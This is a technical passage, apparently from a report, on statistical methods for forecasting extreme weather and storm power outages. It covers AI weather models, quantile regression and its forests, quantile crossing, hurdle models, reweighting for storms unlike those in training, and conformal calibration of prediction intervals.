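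Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020. The ranking for record temperatures depended on which dataset they treated as the truth. Two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5, and HRES had smaller errors against ECMWF's analyses. For record winds, which can bring down power lines, HRES had smaller errors at every lead time, whichever dataset they used. Choosing events because they turned out to be records favors HRES here too, but the AI models' weakness was more consistent for wind than for temperature.

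### Two remedies

GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, produces many sharp forecasts instead of one average. It is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a forecast of the next weather map by removing the noise in small steps, guided by the recent weather. Its training still uses squared error, but only to learn how to remove noise. The early steps determine roughly where the storm is, and the later steps average only over the details not yet determined, so the result is a sharp storm in a specific place. Starting from different noise gives a different storm. If 5 of 50 such forecasts bring winds above 50 m/s to a county, the estimated chance is 10%.

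GenCast's drawback is its computing time. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that each 15-day GenCast forecast took about 30 minutes on a powerful chip, compared with about one minute for FourCastNet 3.

FourCastNet 3 and Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN) use the second remedy, which is to train on CRPS, a score for a whole predicted distribution. For an ensemble, CRPS is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between members, and lower is better. Suppose a place is equally likely to have a 40 m/s wind or no wind. If every member forecasts 20 m/s, the score is 20. If half of a large ensemble forecasts 40 m/s and half forecasts 0, the score is 10, so blurring the two outcomes into their average makes the score worse.

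### How far the ensembles restore extremes

Chalumeau and colleagues tested these models on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For 41 storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the true position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble about 90% of the time, and GenCast did so 78% of the time. Forecasts of peak winds improved much less. Both AI models underestimated these winds in the earlier part of the forecast, while the bias of ECMWF's ensemble stayed below 10%.

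Neither model trains on the squared error of a single forecast, so the double penalty is probably not the cause. The developers trained both models on ERA5 and then adjusted them to ECMWF's analyses, but the forecast intensities still looked more like those in ERA5 than those in ECMWF's analyses. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect that the ERA5 training still affects the forecasts, though their comparison cannot prove it.

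Results for heat are better. Wessel and colleagues examined forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead. Of the record highs, 39–45% were above every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. A routine statistical correction fixed much of this, lowering ECMWF's share to 9–16%. The AI models were still better at forecasting the probability of a record. At three days, their Brier score, which measures the squared error of a forecast probability, was 21–24% lower than that of ECMWF's raw ensemble, while the correction lowered it by only 14%.

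These figures depend on which data are used as the truth. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead of ECMWF's analyses, much of the AI models' advantage disappeared. The AI models also did better when checked against 5,778 weather stations, but 50–52% of record temperatures were still above every AI ensemble member, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's ensemble. A planner who treats the highest member as the worst case will therefore often underestimate record temperatures.

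Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on record winds in 2022. Two days ahead, three of them scored 16–19% better than ECMWF's ensemble on a version of CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution beyond the record. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 forecast winds far beyond the record about five times as often as they occurred. AI ensembles can therefore overstate extremes as well as understate them. The study's grid cells were more than 150 km wide, so its results cannot show how the models handle the strongest winds near a hurricane's center.

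### The 2025 and 2026 hurricane seasons

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its real-time forecasting in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared that season's official forecasts with the average of a Google DeepMind ensemble. In the Atlantic, the DeepMind average predicted storm tracks slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it did better from two to five days ahead.

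It was also the best model for intensity in an Atlantic season with three Category 5 hurricanes, and it roughly matched the official forecasts at most lead times. In the eastern Pacific, it led the individual models in forecasts up to two days ahead, but regional physics-based hurricane models did better beyond that. Averaging the members' peak winds weakens the forecast less than averaging their wind maps, because each member contributes the peak of its own storm, wherever that storm is. ECMWF's global physics-based model had little or no skill at intensity in either ocean, so squared-error training is not the only reason that global models get hurricane strength wrong.

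DeepMind's model kept its lead in track forecasts in 2026, with smaller errors up to September 6 than any other publicly available guidance in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). In October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm. Conventional models had first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Both results concern the storm's path, which smoothing hardly affects, and both come from one developer's model. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, warns against assuming that its competitors are as good.

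### Heavy rain and multiple quantiles

Flood forecasts need finer rainfall detail than global weather data provide. In *Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling*, Najafi, Lagerwall and colleagues (2026) trained a network to turn daily weather on a 25 km grid into rainfall on a 4 km grid. Their baseline minimized absolute error with extra weight on heavy rain, which trains it to predict a weighted median instead of a mean. In Florida, it overstated average rainfall by 43% but predicted 200 mm or more in only 88 of the 2,111 cases where that much fell in a day.

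Najafi and colleagues then gave the network four outputs, for the median and the 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 quantiles, and trained each with the pinball loss. *Beyond MSE* (2026) applies the same idea to short-range rain forecasts. The table shows how many observed cases of at least 200 mm each output of Najafi and colleagues' network caught.

| Output | Florida (2,111 cases) | Texas Gulf Coast (10,720) | California (537) |
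|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88 | 2 | 54 |
| Median | 14 | 7 | 179 |
| 0.95 quantile | 899 | 4,143 | 484 |
| 0.99 quantile | 1,309 | 6,307 | 521 |
| 0.999 quantile | 1,598 | 8,776 | 534 |

The gain is real, but a forecast counts in the last row if its 0.999 quantile exceeds 200 mm, which means only that the forecast chance of such rain is at least 0.1%. Najafi and colleagues use a skill score that measures false alarms as a share of all cases without such rain, of which Florida had 11.6 million. That score implies that the 0.999 output gave about 17,000 false alarms there, or roughly ten for every hit. That may be acceptable for clearing storm drains, but hardly for ordering an evacuation.

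The quantile labels are also approximate. In training the three upper outputs, Najafi and colleagues gave days of heavier rain six times the weight of other days, which pushes the outputs above the quantiles they are labeled with. If a quarter of days get the extra weight, the output labeled 0.95 is actually near the 0.98 quantile. Even so, rain on Florida's wet days exceeded the 0.999 output about 15 times as often as the label implies, partly because counting only wet days leaves out many days when rain did not exceed the output.

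Adding synthetic examples of extreme rain helped only in some places. With 83 synthetic days in the Florida training data, the median output caught 1,038 cases instead of 14, while the baseline improved only from 88 to 95. The same method made California's median forecasts worse. Florida had only 75 cases at 300 mm, and the 0.999 output caught 19 without synthetic data and 23 with it. Najafi and colleagues blame the 25 km input data, which are too coarse to show the small storm systems that produce such rain.

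## How does a model learn to predict quantiles?

Najafi and colleagues trained their rainfall network with the pinball loss, and the same loss can turn almost any forecasting model into a quantile model. For a chosen level τ, an outcome y and a forecast q, the loss is

L(y, q) = τ × (y − q) if y is above q

L(y, q) = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is at or below q.

To see why minimizing this loss leads to the quantile, raise the forecast q by a tiny amount d. Every outcome above q now costs τd less, and every outcome at or below q costs (1 − τ)d more. If F(q) is the probability of an outcome at or below q, the expected loss changes by

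(1 − τ)d × F(q) − τd × (1 − F(q)) = d × (F(q) − τ).

Raising the forecast q reduces the expected loss while F(q) is below τ and increases it once F(q) is above τ. The expected loss is smallest where F(q) reaches τ, and that value of q is by definition the τ-quantile. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) reaches the same condition by setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero.

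The argument also holds when the mean is infinite. Every forecast then has an infinite expected loss, but the losses of two forecasts never differ by more than the distance between the forecasts. The expected difference between their losses is therefore finite, and the quantile is still the best forecast when forecasts are compared by that difference.

### A check with ten counties

The ten counties below are invented. Most of this section uses them.

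| County | Peak gust (m/s) | Tree cover | Customers without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 30% | 400 |
| B | 24 | 70% | 2,500 |
| C | 26 | 20% | 800 |
| D | 28 | 60% | 3,000 |
| E | 30 | 35% | 2,000 |
| F | 32 | 65% | 9,000 |
| G | 34 | 25% | 5,000 |
| H | 36 | 75% | 30,000 |
| I | 38 | 40% | 12,000 |
| J | 40 | 55% | 60,000 |

Suppose first that a forecaster knows nothing about wind or trees and must issue one number for all ten.

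| Forecast | Average pinball loss at level 0.5 | Average pinball loss at level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5,365 | 9,153 |
| 12,000 | 6,365 | 6,553 |
| 30,000 | 11,765 | 4,753 |
| 60,000 | 23,765 | 4,753 |
| 80,000 | 33,765 | 6,753 |

At level 0.5, the best forecast in the table is 3,000, a median of the ten outcomes. At level 0.9, it is 30,000, and nine of the ten counties had that many outages or fewer. The forecast of 60,000 ties with it because any number from the ninth outcome to the tenth does equally well. By convention, forecasters take the smallest of these.

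If 600,000 customers in county J had lost power, the mean across the ten counties would rise from 12,470 to 66,470, but 30,000 would still be a best forecast at level 0.9.

### Linear quantile regression

Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended this minimization from a single number to a linear formula. With one predictor x, the method chooses an intercept a and a slope b that minimize the total pinball loss of the forecasts a + bx over the training cases. Each quantile level has its own line. Fitting lines by absolute error, which gives the median, dates to the 18th century, but Koenker knows of nobody who considered other levels before he and Bassett began work in the mid-1970s.

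The pinball loss consists of straight pieces, so its minimum lies at a corner, where a fitted line with two coefficients passes exactly through two of the training cases. Roughly a fraction τ of the remaining cases lie below the line. More precisely, if N of all n cases lie strictly below a fitted line with k coefficients, then N/n ≤ τ ≤ (N + k)/n.

The model for the ten counties uses the base-10 logarithm of outages as the outcome and the gust as the only predictor. The line at level 0.9 passes through counties B and H, with the other eight below it. The median line passes through A and J, with four counties above it and four below. For a new county with gusts of 35 m/s, the lines give a median of about 14,900 customers and a 90th percentile of about 24,400. These predictions can be converted directly from logarithms to customers because the logarithm of a quantile is the quantile of the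 logarithm.

### The quantile regression forest

The assumption that damage grows linearly with wind is a strong one. *Quantile Regression Forests* (Meinshausen, 2006) avoids it by adapting the random forest. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Grow many regression trees as in an ordinary random forest. Each tree uses a random resample of the training cases and considers a random subset of the predictors at each split. In every leaf, keep all the outcomes and not just their average.
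2. Send the new case down each tree. In each tree, divide a weight of 1 equally among the training cases in the leaf where the new case lands, and give the other cases 0.
3. Average each training case's weight over all the trees.
4. Sort the training cases by outcome and add up their weights from the smallest outcome upwards. The quantile at level τ is the outcome at which the running total reaches τ.

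The estimated chance of an outcome at or below y is the sum of the weights w_i(x) over all training cases whose outcome Y_i is at or below y.

For example, a forest might have only three trees, each grown on all ten counties, and a new county might have gusts of 35 m/s and 50% tree cover. In tree 1, the new county falls in the leaf for gusts above 33 m/s, which contains counties G, H, I and J. In tree 2, it falls in the leaf for tree cover above 45% and gusts above 30 m/s, which contains F, H and J. In tree 3, it falls in the leaf for gusts between 31 and 39 m/s, which contains F, G, H and I.

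| County | Customers without power | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Average weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 5,000 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| F | 9,000 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.194 | 0.361 |
| I | 12,000 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.167 | 0.528 |
| H | 30,000 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.278 | 0.806 |
| J | 60,000 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.194 | 1.000 |

The running total passes 0.1 at county G, 0.5 at county I and 0.9 at county J, so the forest's median is 12,000 customers and its 80% prediction interval runs from 5,000 to 60,000. The weighted average of the outcomes is 24,600, which is what an ordinary random forest with the same trees would forecast. So a utility that already runs a random forest can add quantiles without changing its point forecasts.

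The estimated percentiles can be coarse. In the example, the 80th percentile is 30,000 and the 81st is 60,000, because no county lies between them. He and others discuss this problem in their 2015 manuscript on Connecticut, *Nonparametric Tree-based Predictive Modeling of Storm Outages on an Electric Distribution Network*. To estimate every percentile, they would like more than 100 observations in each leaf, but leaves that large can mix dissimilar places and bias the forecast. In practice, smaller leaves can be enough because a forest pools the leaves of many trees. In the example, five counties share the weight although no leaf holds more than four.

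Meinshausen's tests used 1,000 trees and leaves of more than 10 observations. Coleman and colleagues used minimum sizes of 5 or 10 for their hurricane forests, choosing the settings that minimized the forest's error on cases left out of each tree's resample. That measure is based on the squared error of the mean, so the chosen settings may not suit the 90th percentile.

The algorithm never uses the pinball loss, even to grow the trees. At each step, it chooses the split that most reduces the squared error. Suppose that old power lines make outages more erratic without changing their average. Splitting on the age of the lines would hardly reduce the squared error, so the trees would tend not to split on it, and the forest would give old and new lines similar intervals.

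Meinshausen proved that the estimated distribution converges to the true one as data accumulate, provided that each leaf holds more and more cases but a shrinking share of the total. The proof also assumes independent observations and a continuous outcome. Counties hit by the same hurricane are not independent, and counties without outages all have an outcome of exactly zero, so the theorem gives weaker assurance for real storms. The forest also cannot forecast an outcome larger than the largest in its training data.

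Implementations differ from the textbook algorithm in small ways. According to its manual, the R package *quantregForest*, by Meinshausen and Heinze, stores one randomly chosen observation per leaf to save memory. With 1,000 trees, this adds random error of up to about one percentage point to an estimated probability of 0.9. Coleman and colleagues instead changed the weights within each leaf, giving more weight to counties whose predictors resemble those of the counties in the coming storm's path.

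### Gradient boosting and neural networks

Gradient boosting uses the pinball loss to predict quantiles. It starts with a constant forecast and adds small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the current forecast. At level 0.9, each training case above its forecast pushes that forecast up with strength 0.9, and each case below pushes it down with strength 0.1. The pushes in a leaf balance when a tenth of its cases lie above their forecasts.

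Under quantile loss, the size of a miss does not affect how strongly it shifts the forecast, so one catastrophe cannot pull up the forecasts for a whole group of ordinary counties the way it can under squared error.

A boosted model usually learns one quantile level at a time. *Hurricane outage impact forecast*, an openly available model for hurricanes in the southeastern United States and along the Gulf Coast, consists of three boosted models, one each for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Each learns the logarithm of one plus the peak number of customers without power. The software then converts the forecasts back to numbers of customers.

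Neural networks learn quantiles the same way, because the pinball loss can fit any formula with adjustable parameters, as Koenker notes. One network can predict several quantiles, with an output for each level, by training on the sum of their losses. The outputs share the earlier layers, so the network learns only once which weather patterns matter. Extreme quantiles are harder to learn. Of the 5,015 county observations that Coleman and colleagues collected, only about five would lie above a correct 0.999 quantile, and those five would largely determine the estimate.

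### When the 95th percentile falls below the 90th

The true 95th percentile can never be lower than the 90th, but separately fitted models can predict one that is. Statisticians call this quantile crossing. In the ten-county example, the median line rises more steeply than the 90th percentile line, and the two cross at about 42 m/s, just beyond the strongest gust in the data. For a county with gusts of 45 m/s, the predicted median is 241,000 customers and the predicted 90th percentile is 193,000.

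Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, explain that estimated quantile curves can cross because there are too few data to estimate each curve precisely, or because the model has the wrong form, which can cause crossing however many data there are. Straight lines are especially prone to crossing because two lines that are not parallel always meet somewhere. The danger for an emergency planner is that they cross at the high wind speeds of a severe storm.

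Crossing can be very common. In *Random Forest-Informed Cellular Automaton for Large-Scale Wildfire Spread Modelling*, Chen, Saha and Wang (2026) predicted how far Canadian wildfires spread in a day. They trained separate boosted models for the 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles on the 2021 fire season and tested them on the next three seasons. The table shows how often the predicted 95th percentile fell below the predicted 90th.

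| Predictors | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, terrain and roads | 15% | 15% | 21% |
| The same, plus ecological zone | 56% | 78% | 68% |
| The same as the first row, plus the previous day's fire growth | 3% | 5% | 5% |

When the model included ecological zones, its predicted 95th percentile was below its predicted 90th more often than not. No outcomes can fall between the percentiles when they are reversed. About 5% of outcomes should fall between them, but only 0.9% to 2.3% did. Among the cases with the percentiles in the right order, the share works out at 3.9% to 5.1%, so the reversals explain most of the shortfall.

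The pinball loss is computed separately for each percentile, so it does not penalize a model for predicting a higher percentile below a lower one. In 2023, the model with ecological zones had the lowest loss of the three at the 90th percentile, even though predicted percentiles crossed in 78% of cases. Quantiles that rarely cross can also be inaccurate. The model with the previous day's growth rarely had crossings, but 34% to 45% of outcomes fell between its 75th and 95th percentiles, where 20% should have.

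The simplest way to fix predicted quantiles that cross is to sort them for each case, as *Hurricane outage impact forecast* does. Chernozhukov and colleagues proved that the sorted curve as a whole is never further from the true one than the original, regardless of the method that produced the original. But sorting can make an individual quantile worse. Suppose the true 90th and 95th percentiles are 30,000 and 40,000 customers, and the forecasts are 55,000 and 45,000. Sorting cuts the error at the 90th percentile from 25,000 to 15,000 but raises the error at the 95th from 5,000 to 15,000, so a planner who uses only the 95th percentile gets a worse forecast. The total absolute error stays the same, and the total squared error falls by 31%.

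Other repairs prevent crossing during or after fitting:

- Fit all the quantiles together, under a constraint that keeps them in order.
- Assume that the predictors only shift and stretch a single distribution. The quantiles then cannot cross, but the assumption is often false.
- Replace the crossed values with their average. For the county with 45 m/s gusts, both would become 217,000. In a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues, sorting did significantly better than this.
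- Have a neural network output the lowest quantile and then the positive gaps between successive quantiles.

A quantile regression forest needs none of these, because it reads all its quantiles from one running total.

Sorting crossed forecasts puts them in order but does not fix the model that produced them. For the 45 m/s county, sorting gives a median of 193,000 and a 90th percentile of 241,000, which look reasonable but still come from extending two lines beyond the data. If crossing persists with plenty of data, Chernozhukov and colleagues advise treating it as a sign that the model is too rigid and making the model more flexible. Forecasters should therefore count the crossings before sorting removes them.

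### Outcomes that are mostly zero

Most counties have no serious outage on most days, and even a storm leaves many places untouched. Let p be the chance that a county has any outage, given its predictors, and let G(y) be the chance that an outage, if one occurs, affects y customers or fewer. An outcome is at or below y if there is no outage, or if there is one and it is that small:

F(y) = (1 − p) + p × G(y).

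To find the quantile at level τ, set F(y) equal to τ and solve for G(y):

G(y) = (τ − (1 − p)) / p = 1 − (1 − τ) / p.

The overall quantile at level τ is therefore the quantile of actual outages at the lower level 1 − (1 − τ)/p. If τ is at or below 1 − p, the overall quantile is zero.

If p is 0.2, the worst 10% of all cases are the worse half of the 20% that have an outage, so the overall 90th percentile is the median size of actual outages (1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5). If p is 0.05, the 90th percentile is zero, because 95% of cases have no outage. The next table takes the sizes of actual outages from the lognormal county example.

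| Chance of any outage | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,500 | 46,500 | 163,000 |
| 50% | 10,300 | 27,500 | 118,000 |
| 20% | 4,100 | 10,000 | 72,000 |
| 12% | 2,500 | 3,100 | 53,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 0 | 27,500 |

In the last row, the mean is higher than the 90th percentile, which is zero even though there is a 1% chance that more than 27,500 customers will be without power.

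Many outage models are already hurdle models, which have one stage for whether an outage happens and another for its size. Biswas and Nazari (2026), in *Census Tract-Level Power Outage Prediction and Sensitivity Analysis During Extreme Events*, built one for 290 census tracts in Detroit and four storms in 2024. Only 27.4% of the 1,160 combinations of tract and storm had an outage. Their model multiplies the probability of an outage by the average number of customers affected when one occurs, so it predicts an expected value, not a quantile. It explained only 11.6% of the variance.

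Replacing the average in that product with a conditional quantile does not fix this. If the chance of an outage is 5% and the conditional 99th percentile is 163,000 customers, the product is about 8,200, but the overall 99th percentile is 27,500.

The correct method uses a different quantile level from the second stage for each case. In the Detroit storm of January 2024, 55.9% of tracts lost power, and in the storm of June 27–29, 14.1% did. For a tract with the average chance of losing power in each storm, the overall 90th percentile is the 82nd percentile of outage sizes in January and the 29th in June. The second stage must therefore predict many quantiles.

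Other fields already do this. Heras, Moreno and Vilar-Zanón (2018), in *An application of two-stage quantile regression to insurance ratemaking*, use logistic regression to estimate the chance that a policyholder makes a claim and quantile regression to estimate the cost. Wang and Wang (2025), in *A Semiparametric Quantile Single-Index Model for Zero-Inflated Outcomes*, apply a more flexible version to counts of gut microbes. They warn that the estimates become unstable when τ is close to 1 − p. In the table's example, raising the chance of an outage from 10% to 15% moves the 90th percentile from zero to about 6,000 customers, so a small error in the first stage can change whether a county appears to need crews. Wang and Wang handle this by drawing a straight line from zero to the estimate at the nearest level where it is stable.

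A quantile regression forest doesn't need the first stage, because its leaves keep the zeros along with the other outcomes. If 95% of the weight falls on counties with no outages, the forest's 90th percentile is zero.

Readers of a two-stage forecast also need to know whether its interval applies only if an outage happens. Golkar and colleagues defined an event as at least 5% of a county's housing units without power for at least a day. Of their six-hour county records, 98.0% contained no event. They fitted the 5th and 95th percentiles only to the records with events, so each interval gives the likely severity if an event occurs. For a county with the average 2% chance of an event, severity exceeds the 95th percentile in about one six-hour period in a thousand. For a county with a 50% chance, it does so in one in 40. Two counties can therefore have the same upper limit but very different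 chances of exceeding it, so readers also need the event probability from the first stage.

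## Do the intervals hold for a storm unlike those in the data?

Whether the intervals hold depends on how much the test storms differ from the training storms. Outage researchers have tested on random locations held back from every storm, on whole storms held back from training, and on a later year, and the results differ sharply between these designs.

### Random locations from storms already in the data

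*Nonparametric Tree-based Predictive Modeling of Storm Outages on an Electric Distribution Network* (He et al.) uses 89 storms that hit the Connecticut territory of the utility Eversource between 2005 and 2014, from thunderstorms to Hurricanes Irene and Sandy. The study divides the territory into 2,851 cells, each 2 km by 2 km, and counts the outages in each cell, meaning places that need a repair crew rather than customers without power. For every storm, it trains on a random two-thirds of the cells and tests on the rest.

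One study compared a quantile regression forest with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a model that adds up many small trees and assumes the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere. With the test cells grouped into towns, the forest's 80% intervals contained the outcome in 84% of towns for Irene and 87% for Sandy, compared with 69% and 77% for BART.

The forest's good figures measure how well a model estimates missing outage counts in a storm when it already has some of the others. A typical test cell has eight neighbors, and the chance that all eight were also test cells is about 1 in 6,600. The forest therefore nearly always had outage counts from at least one neighboring cell, while a planner on the day before landfall has none from the coming storm. The weather inputs came from simulations tied to analyses of the actual weather, so the test also left out much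 of the error in a real forecast. Even with these advantages, outcomes fell outside the intervals more often in severe storms than in moderate ones.

Random splits can overstate coverage in other fields too. In *SteelAgent* (2026), 90% intervals for the strength of steel contained 91% of randomly chosen test samples, but coverage was 52 percentage points below the target when all the test samples came from a data source absent from training.

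### From towns to the whole territory

A utility requests crews for its whole territory, so it also needs an interval for the storm's total outages. The forest's 80% intervals for storm totals contained the outcome only about 28% of the time, and BART's contained it 36% to 60% of the time. For Irene, the forest predicted 4,311 to 4,666 outages in the test cells, and there were 4,890.

Adding up the local quantiles would not have solved this. For 100 counties like the one in the county example, the 10th percentiles sum to 215,000 customers and the 90th percentiles to 4.65 million. If the counties vary independently, high counts in some places offset low counts in others, and the true 80% interval for the total is only about 1.6 to 2.5 million. The sum of the 90th percentiles would equal the 90th percentile of the total if the counts in all the counties rose and fell together.

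Adding quantiles can also give a total that is much too low. If each of 100 counties has a 5% chance of an outage, every county's 90th percentile is zero, and so is their sum. But if the counties are independent, the chance of at least one outage is above 99%.

He and others used a better method, drawing 10,000 values from each cell's predicted distribution, adding the draws across cells, and taking the interval from the 10,000 totals. However, they drew each cell's values separately, which treats the cells' errors as independent. In a real storm, the cells share errors. If the simulated wind is too weak across the state, the forecast will be too low in nearly every cell.

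Suppose there are n cells, the error in each has a standard deviation s, and the errors in any two cells have a correlation ρ. Then

standard deviation of the total error = s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

If each cell's error has standard deviation s, the total error over 950 uncorrelated cells has a standard deviation of about 31s. With a correlation of 0.01 between cells, it is about 100s, so an interval that ignores the correlation is less than a third as wide as it should be. If the total error follows a bell curve, an interval meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time then contains it only 31% of the time. A correlation that would be very hard to detect between two cells is therefore enough to explain a result like the forest's 28%.

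He and others blame biases that accumulate as cells are added together. This is much the same explanation, because a bias common to all the cells in a storm is a shared error. In the published abstract, they recommend using both models, because the forest gave better intervals for cells and towns and BART did so for larger areas. Another repair would be to simulate the shared error by drawing one error for the whole storm from the errors in past storm totals and applying it to every cell. The 89 storms would supply 89 such errors, but only two would come from hurricanes.

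### Whole storms held out

Coleman and colleagues ran a harder test with their 17 hurricanes and tropical storms. For each storm, they trained a quantile regression forest on the other 16 and forecast the outcome in every county the storm affected. They report results for six storms. The last column gives the typical factor by which the forecasts were too high or too low.

| Storm | Coverage of 80% intervals | Upper end divided by lower end | Typical miss |
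|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew (2016) | 89% | 495 | 4-fold |
| Nate (2017) | 88% | 323 | 5-fold |
| Harvey (2017) | 76% | 264 | 6-fold |
| Arthur (2014) | 69% | 183 | 7-fold |
| Sandy (2012) | 58% | 173 | 10-fold |
| Irma (2017) | 37% | 254 | 15-fold |

Coverage averaged 69% across the six storms, but only Arthur was close to that average. Intervals for counties in the same storm tend to miss together, so an emergency manager gets either a good set of intervals or a bad one.

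The width of the intervals was little help in spotting poor forecasts. The forest's intervals for Sandy were the narrowest of the six, although its forecasts for that storm were among the worst.

Coleman and colleagues chose the forest's settings by its error on the counties left out of each tree's resample. This check has the same flaw as a random split, because the left-out counties come from the same storms as the counties the tree was trained on. It greatly underestimated the error on the held-out storm in five of the six cases.

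The wind speeds in this study came from the National Hurricane Center's historical record of each storm. Forecasting before landfall is harder still, because the storm's predicted track and strength would also contain errors.

### Covariate shift and reweighting

Coleman and colleagues treat the problem as covariate shift. They assume that the distribution of the predictors changes between the training data and the new storm, but the distribution of outages for given predictors stays the same. Under this assumption, Irma brought a different mixture of counties and winds, but a county with 50 m/s gusts, sandy soil and dense pines would suffer the same range of outages in Irma as in any other hurricane.

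If that is true, the forecaster can give more weight to past counties that resemble those in the new storm's path. The correct weight for a county with predictors x is

w(x) = (density of x in the new storm) / (density of x in the training data).

The next table shows an invented example with 1,000 training counties.

| Gusts | Share of training counties | Share of counties in the new storm | Weight |
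|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Strong | 18% | 50% | 2.8 |
| Violent | 2% | 30% | 15 |

The 20 counties with violent gusts now carry 30% of the total weight. Such uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 168, so the 1,000 counties provide about as much information as 168 equally weighted ones.

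The weights are also hard to estimate when there are 75 predictors. One approach trains a classifier to tell new counties from old ones and divides the probability that a county is new by the probability that it is old. A 99% probability of being new gives a weight of 99, and 99.5% gives a weight of 199, so an error of half a percentage point about doubles the weight. Coleman and colleagues chose a smoother method that estimates the ratio directly. They used the weights both to grow the trees and to calculate the quantiles.

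In a simulation where covariate shift was the only problem, reweighting cut the root mean squared error from 0.244 to 0.157, and the true weights would have cut it to 0.113. The gains for real storms were much smaller.

| Storm | Coverage, ordinary forest | Coverage, reweighted forest |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew | 89% | 89% |
| Nate | 86% | 85% |
| Harvey | 77% | 80% |
| Arthur | 67% | 67% |
| Sandy | 55% | 54% |
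| Irma | 38% | 46% |

The ordinary forest's figures differ slightly from those in the earlier table because Coleman and colleagues used the same settings for every storm in this comparison. On their own combined score for accuracy, width and coverage, reweighting helped for three storms and hurt for three. The score improved most for Irma, but more than half of its counties still had outcomes outside their intervals.

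One reason is that they limited the weights, raising each to a power between 0 and 1 to keep the effective sample size at no less than 75% of the data. For Irma the power was 0.0084, so a county with a raw weight a million times another's counted only 12% more. The limit keeps the forest stable but removes most of the correction for Irma, where it is needed most.

The weights for Sandy needed no such limit, which implies that its counties looked much like those in the training data. Coverage was still poor, so the relationship between the predictors and the outages may have been different. Sandy caused severe coastal flooding, for example, and the listed predictors include no measure of storm surge. Reweighting cannot correct for something the predictors do not measure. Coleman and colleagues conclude that the method can handle only small shifts.

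### How conformal calibration works

Conformal calibration measures how wrong the model's intervals were on cases the model has not seen, then adjusts the intervals accordingly. The version for quantile forecasts has four steps.

1. Train the model to predict a low and a high quantile.
2. Apply it to a separate calibration set. Give each case the score E = max(low − y, y − high), where y is the outcome. The score is positive if the outcome is outside the interval and negative if it is inside.
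3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. Take the one at position (n + 1) × the desired coverage, rounded up. This is the offset.
4. For each new case, subtract the offset from the low quantile and add it to the high one.

Suppose nine calibration counties have scores of −6,000, −3,000, −2,000, −1,200, −1,000, 100, 500, 2,000 and 6,000 customers. The five negative scores are for outcomes inside their intervals. For 80% coverage, the adjustment is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 2,000. A new interval of 3,000 to 18,000 customers is widened by 2,000 at each end, to 1,000 to 20,000.

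The method works if the new county is exchangeable with the nine others, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely. Its score then has the same chance of taking each of the ten ranks, so the chance that it is among the eight smallest is 80%. This holds for any tail exponent and any model, although a poor model will have wide intervals.

The coverage guarantee is an average over all cases, so good coverage of ordinary storms can make up for bad coverage of hurricanes. It also fails if the new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, or if the model was trained on the calibration cases.

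### A quiet year followed by a violent one

Golkar and colleagues trained the method on their national data from 2022, calibrated it on 2023 and tested it on 2024, aiming for 90% coverage. Because the intervals apply only if an outage event occurs, the coverage figures include only county records with events. Severity is the number of customers without power divided by the number of housing units.

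| Events in 2024 | Coverage, one offset for all | Coverage, separate offset for each hazard |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86% | 88% |
| Tropical cyclone | 48% | 79% |
| Flood | 58% | 84% |
| Convective storm | 78% | 88% |

With a single offset, coverage was above 83% for winter storms and wind. Coverage fell as predicted severity rose, from 90% in the lowest tenth of events to 75% in the highest, so the intervals failed most often for the events that matter most to an emergency planner.

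The overall coverage of 86% is oddly high. Golkar and colleagues list 8,174 event records for these five hazards. Even if the intervals had covered every winter and wind event, average coverage across those records would be 72%. So either the overall figure includes many events outside the five classes, or the counts come from a different sample. Either way, a utility in hurricane country should not rely on the 86% figure.

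Golkar and colleagues attribute the failure to a change in the mix of hazards. Tropical cyclone records rose about fourfold, from 448 in the calibration year, 2023, to 1,783 in the test year, 2024, when the storms included Beryl, Helene and Milton. Hurricane Idalia struck Florida as a major hurricane in August 2023, so they overstate the contrast when they describe 2023 as a year without a major hurricane landfall on the US mainland and 2024 as a year with three.

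The change in mix cannot be the whole explanation. An offset calculated from the 2023 tropical events alone raised coverage in 2024 from 48% to 79%, so it must have been much larger than the common offset. The common offset would therefore have covered tropical events poorly in 2023 too, but there were too few of them to affect the average.

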